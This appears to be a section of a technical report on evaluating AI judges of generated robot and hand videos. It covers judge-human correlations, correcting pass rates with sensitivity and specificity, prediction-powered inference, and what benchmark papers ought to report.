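A specialised judge trained on human ratings of one kind of output learns which faults matter in that output and how strictly the raters scored them, but what it learns may not apply to other kinds. The correlations below come from RoboJudge-Bench, where Ma and colleagues combined physics and instruction following into one overall figure.

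| Judge | Designed for | Correlation with people on robot and hand videos |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy2's judge | General physical common sense | 0.10 |
| VideoScore2 | General quality of generated video | 0.20 |
| PhyJudge-9B | Physics in generated video | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | General use | 0.63 |
| RoboJudge-9B | Robot and hand videos | 0.72 |

VideoPhy2's judge and VideoScore2 were far worse here than a general model with no training in scoring video, probably because the material was unfamiliar to them. Ma and colleagues count only 11 of the 3,397 videos in VideoPhy2's test set in the category that covers robots and hands at work. The specialised judges also used their original prompts, so some of their scores may measure something slightly different.

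Training a judge to match human scores more closely on one kind of video can improve or worsen its results on other tests. RoboJudge-9B is the most accurate judge in its own domain, robot and hand videos. The last stage of its training rewarded it each time its score exactly matched the human one, which raised its correlation with human scores in that domain from 0.700 to 0.719. Its result on VideoPhy2, an outside test, also improved, but its result on another, Physion-Eval, fell from 0.105 to 0.093, on a scale where 0 is guessing.

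A specialised judge therefore suits a team that keeps testing the same kind of video and has the resources to collect the ratings, which in RoboJudge's case covered more than 12,000 videos. It is harder to use for a public leaderboard, because the next generator entered may have faults that are new to the judge. The leaderboard's makers would have to check the judge against human ratings again for each new generator.

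### Correcting a pass rate

Human labels can also correct a judge's results without any retraining. Two numbers describe a judge that passes or fails each video. Sensitivity is the share of good videos that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad videos that it fails. The observed pass rate mixes good videos that the judge rightly passed with bad ones that it wrongly passed:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

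Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval.

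Suppose a judge passes 80% of a generator's videos, and a human-labelled sample shows that it passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Its specificity, the share of bad videos it rejects, is 0.7, so the true share of good videos is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.65, or about 77%. If the judge instead passes 50% of the bad videos and its overall pass rate is still 80%, the true share is 0.3 / 0.45, or about 67%.

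The labelled sample has to include every system, because the judge's error rate can differ between them. Suppose generator A's bad videos have obvious faults and the judge passes 30% of them, while generator B's have subtle faults and it passes 50%. Overall, the judge passes 80% of A's videos and 82% of B's. A team that labels only A's videos and applies the same correction to both will estimate that 77% of A's videos and 80% of B's are good. Only 71% of B's are good, so the corrected ranking is wrong.

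Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when Mistral Large judged biology answers from two language models. The judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1) was 0.38 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for those of Gemma 3 12B, so it was nearly guessing about Gemma. Applying one shared correction to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The correction formula divides by J, so any error in the observed rate grows as J shrinks. An error of 2 points becomes 3 points when J is 0.65 and 20 points when it is 0.1. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction eventually became less accurate than the judge's raw scores.

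The laboratory videos in Fu and colleagues' benchmark suggest the same would happen with generated procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol was far more lenient with LTX 2.3 than with MiniMax H3, so a correction based on MiniMax's videos would leave most of LTX's false credit in place.

Lee and colleagues point out that the formula still works when the share of good videos differs between the labelled sample and the benchmark. This holds only if the judge's accuracy on good videos and its accuracy on bad videos are each the same in both sets.

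### What do the human labels buy?

Correcting a judge with human labels makes sense only if it beats using the labels alone. If people label 200 randomly chosen videos from a generator with a true pass rate of 77%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.8 points without any judge. If they instead use 100 good and 100 bad videos to measure the accuracy of the first judge in the example above, the corrected pass rate has a margin of about 6 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other videos. The judge therefore adds no precision, and finding 100 bad videos from this generator would mean labelling more than 400.

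Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the example has an observed rate of 30%, a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, so the corrected rate is exactly zero. The interval is cut off at zero, which makes it look narrower than it would for a typical system.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the human pass rate on a random sample and uses the judge to estimate whether that sample was unusually good or bad:

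true rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other videos − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose people pass 78% of 200 videos from one generator. The judge passes 82% of the same videos and 80% of several thousand others, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The estimate is 78 + (80 − 82) = 76% with λ at 1, and 77% with λ at 0.5. The method chooses λ from the data and makes it small when the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with people's, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. The method also doesn't divide by J. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals stayed reliable even where the shared correction failed.

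For the generator with a true rate of 77%, this would reduce the margin of error from 5.8 points to about 4.3. Without a judge, reaching that margin would take about 375 labels instead of 200. If the true rate is 67% and the judge passes half the bad videos, using the judge with 200 labels would be as precise as using about 280 labels alone.

Such savings may have a limit. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and others that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. It is unclear how to compare the capabilities of a model that watches videos and one that generates them, but the gains in these examples are also less than twofold.

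The method also needs many more judged videos than labelled ones. VibeVideoBench has 239 tasks, so if people labelled 200 of a system's videos, at most 39 would be left for the judge. The labels must come from a random sample of each system's own videos. Labelling 200 videos for each of nine systems would mean 1,800 videos in total, more than twice as many as the 20 trained annotators scored for RoboJudge-Bench, and each new system would add another 200.

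That is a lot of work for a leaderboard that only sorts systems into broad tiers, where a smaller check for large differences in the judge's leniency may be enough. It is easier to justify when someone will act on the pass rate itself, for example by letting a robot run unsupervised. The correction can't be more accurate than the human labels, because it treats them as the truth.

### What should a paper report?

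A paper should name the judge's exact version, the dates it ran and the service that provided it. It should also publish the full prompt, the frame rate, the rule for unreadable replies and the method that turns verdicts into scores. For text, Lushtaku and colleagues' software automatically saves much of the equivalent information, including the command that started the run, the settings for shortening long answers and the versions of the main software packages.

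The full set of raw verdicts matters as much as the settings, because other researchers can use it to recalculate the ranking under a different rule for ties or undecided checks, or to look for a bias that nobody suspected at the time. If the judge compared each pair in both orders, the benchmark's makers should keep both verdicts, as Lushtaku and colleagues do, because an average doesn't show how often the two conflicted. They should also store the videos and any anchor items so that a later judge can rescore them.

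A benchmark should report its judge's agreement with people separately for each dimension. GPT-5.5's overall correlation on RoboJudge-Bench, for example, hides how much worse it does on physics than on instructions, which would mislead someone choosing a simulator for its physics. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between the systems compared, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that isn't enough to justify a shared correction, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. For panels, Kohli suggests publishing the effective number of judges and treating results with caution if it is less than half the actual number. By that standard, even a panel of five with Kohli's error correlation would need a warning.

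Finally, a paper should show its results under a second judge, preferably an open-weight one. *Apple-π* did this for seven of its eleven systems and published the agreement between judges for each part of the benchmark, which showed that the ranking was much less stable for isolating objects than for generating motion. Ruan and colleagues checked GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash on four of their eleven tasks before using GPT-4o alone. A partial check costs far less than running two judges throughout, but it should include the systems at the top of the leaderboard, where a small difference between judges is most likely to change the order.
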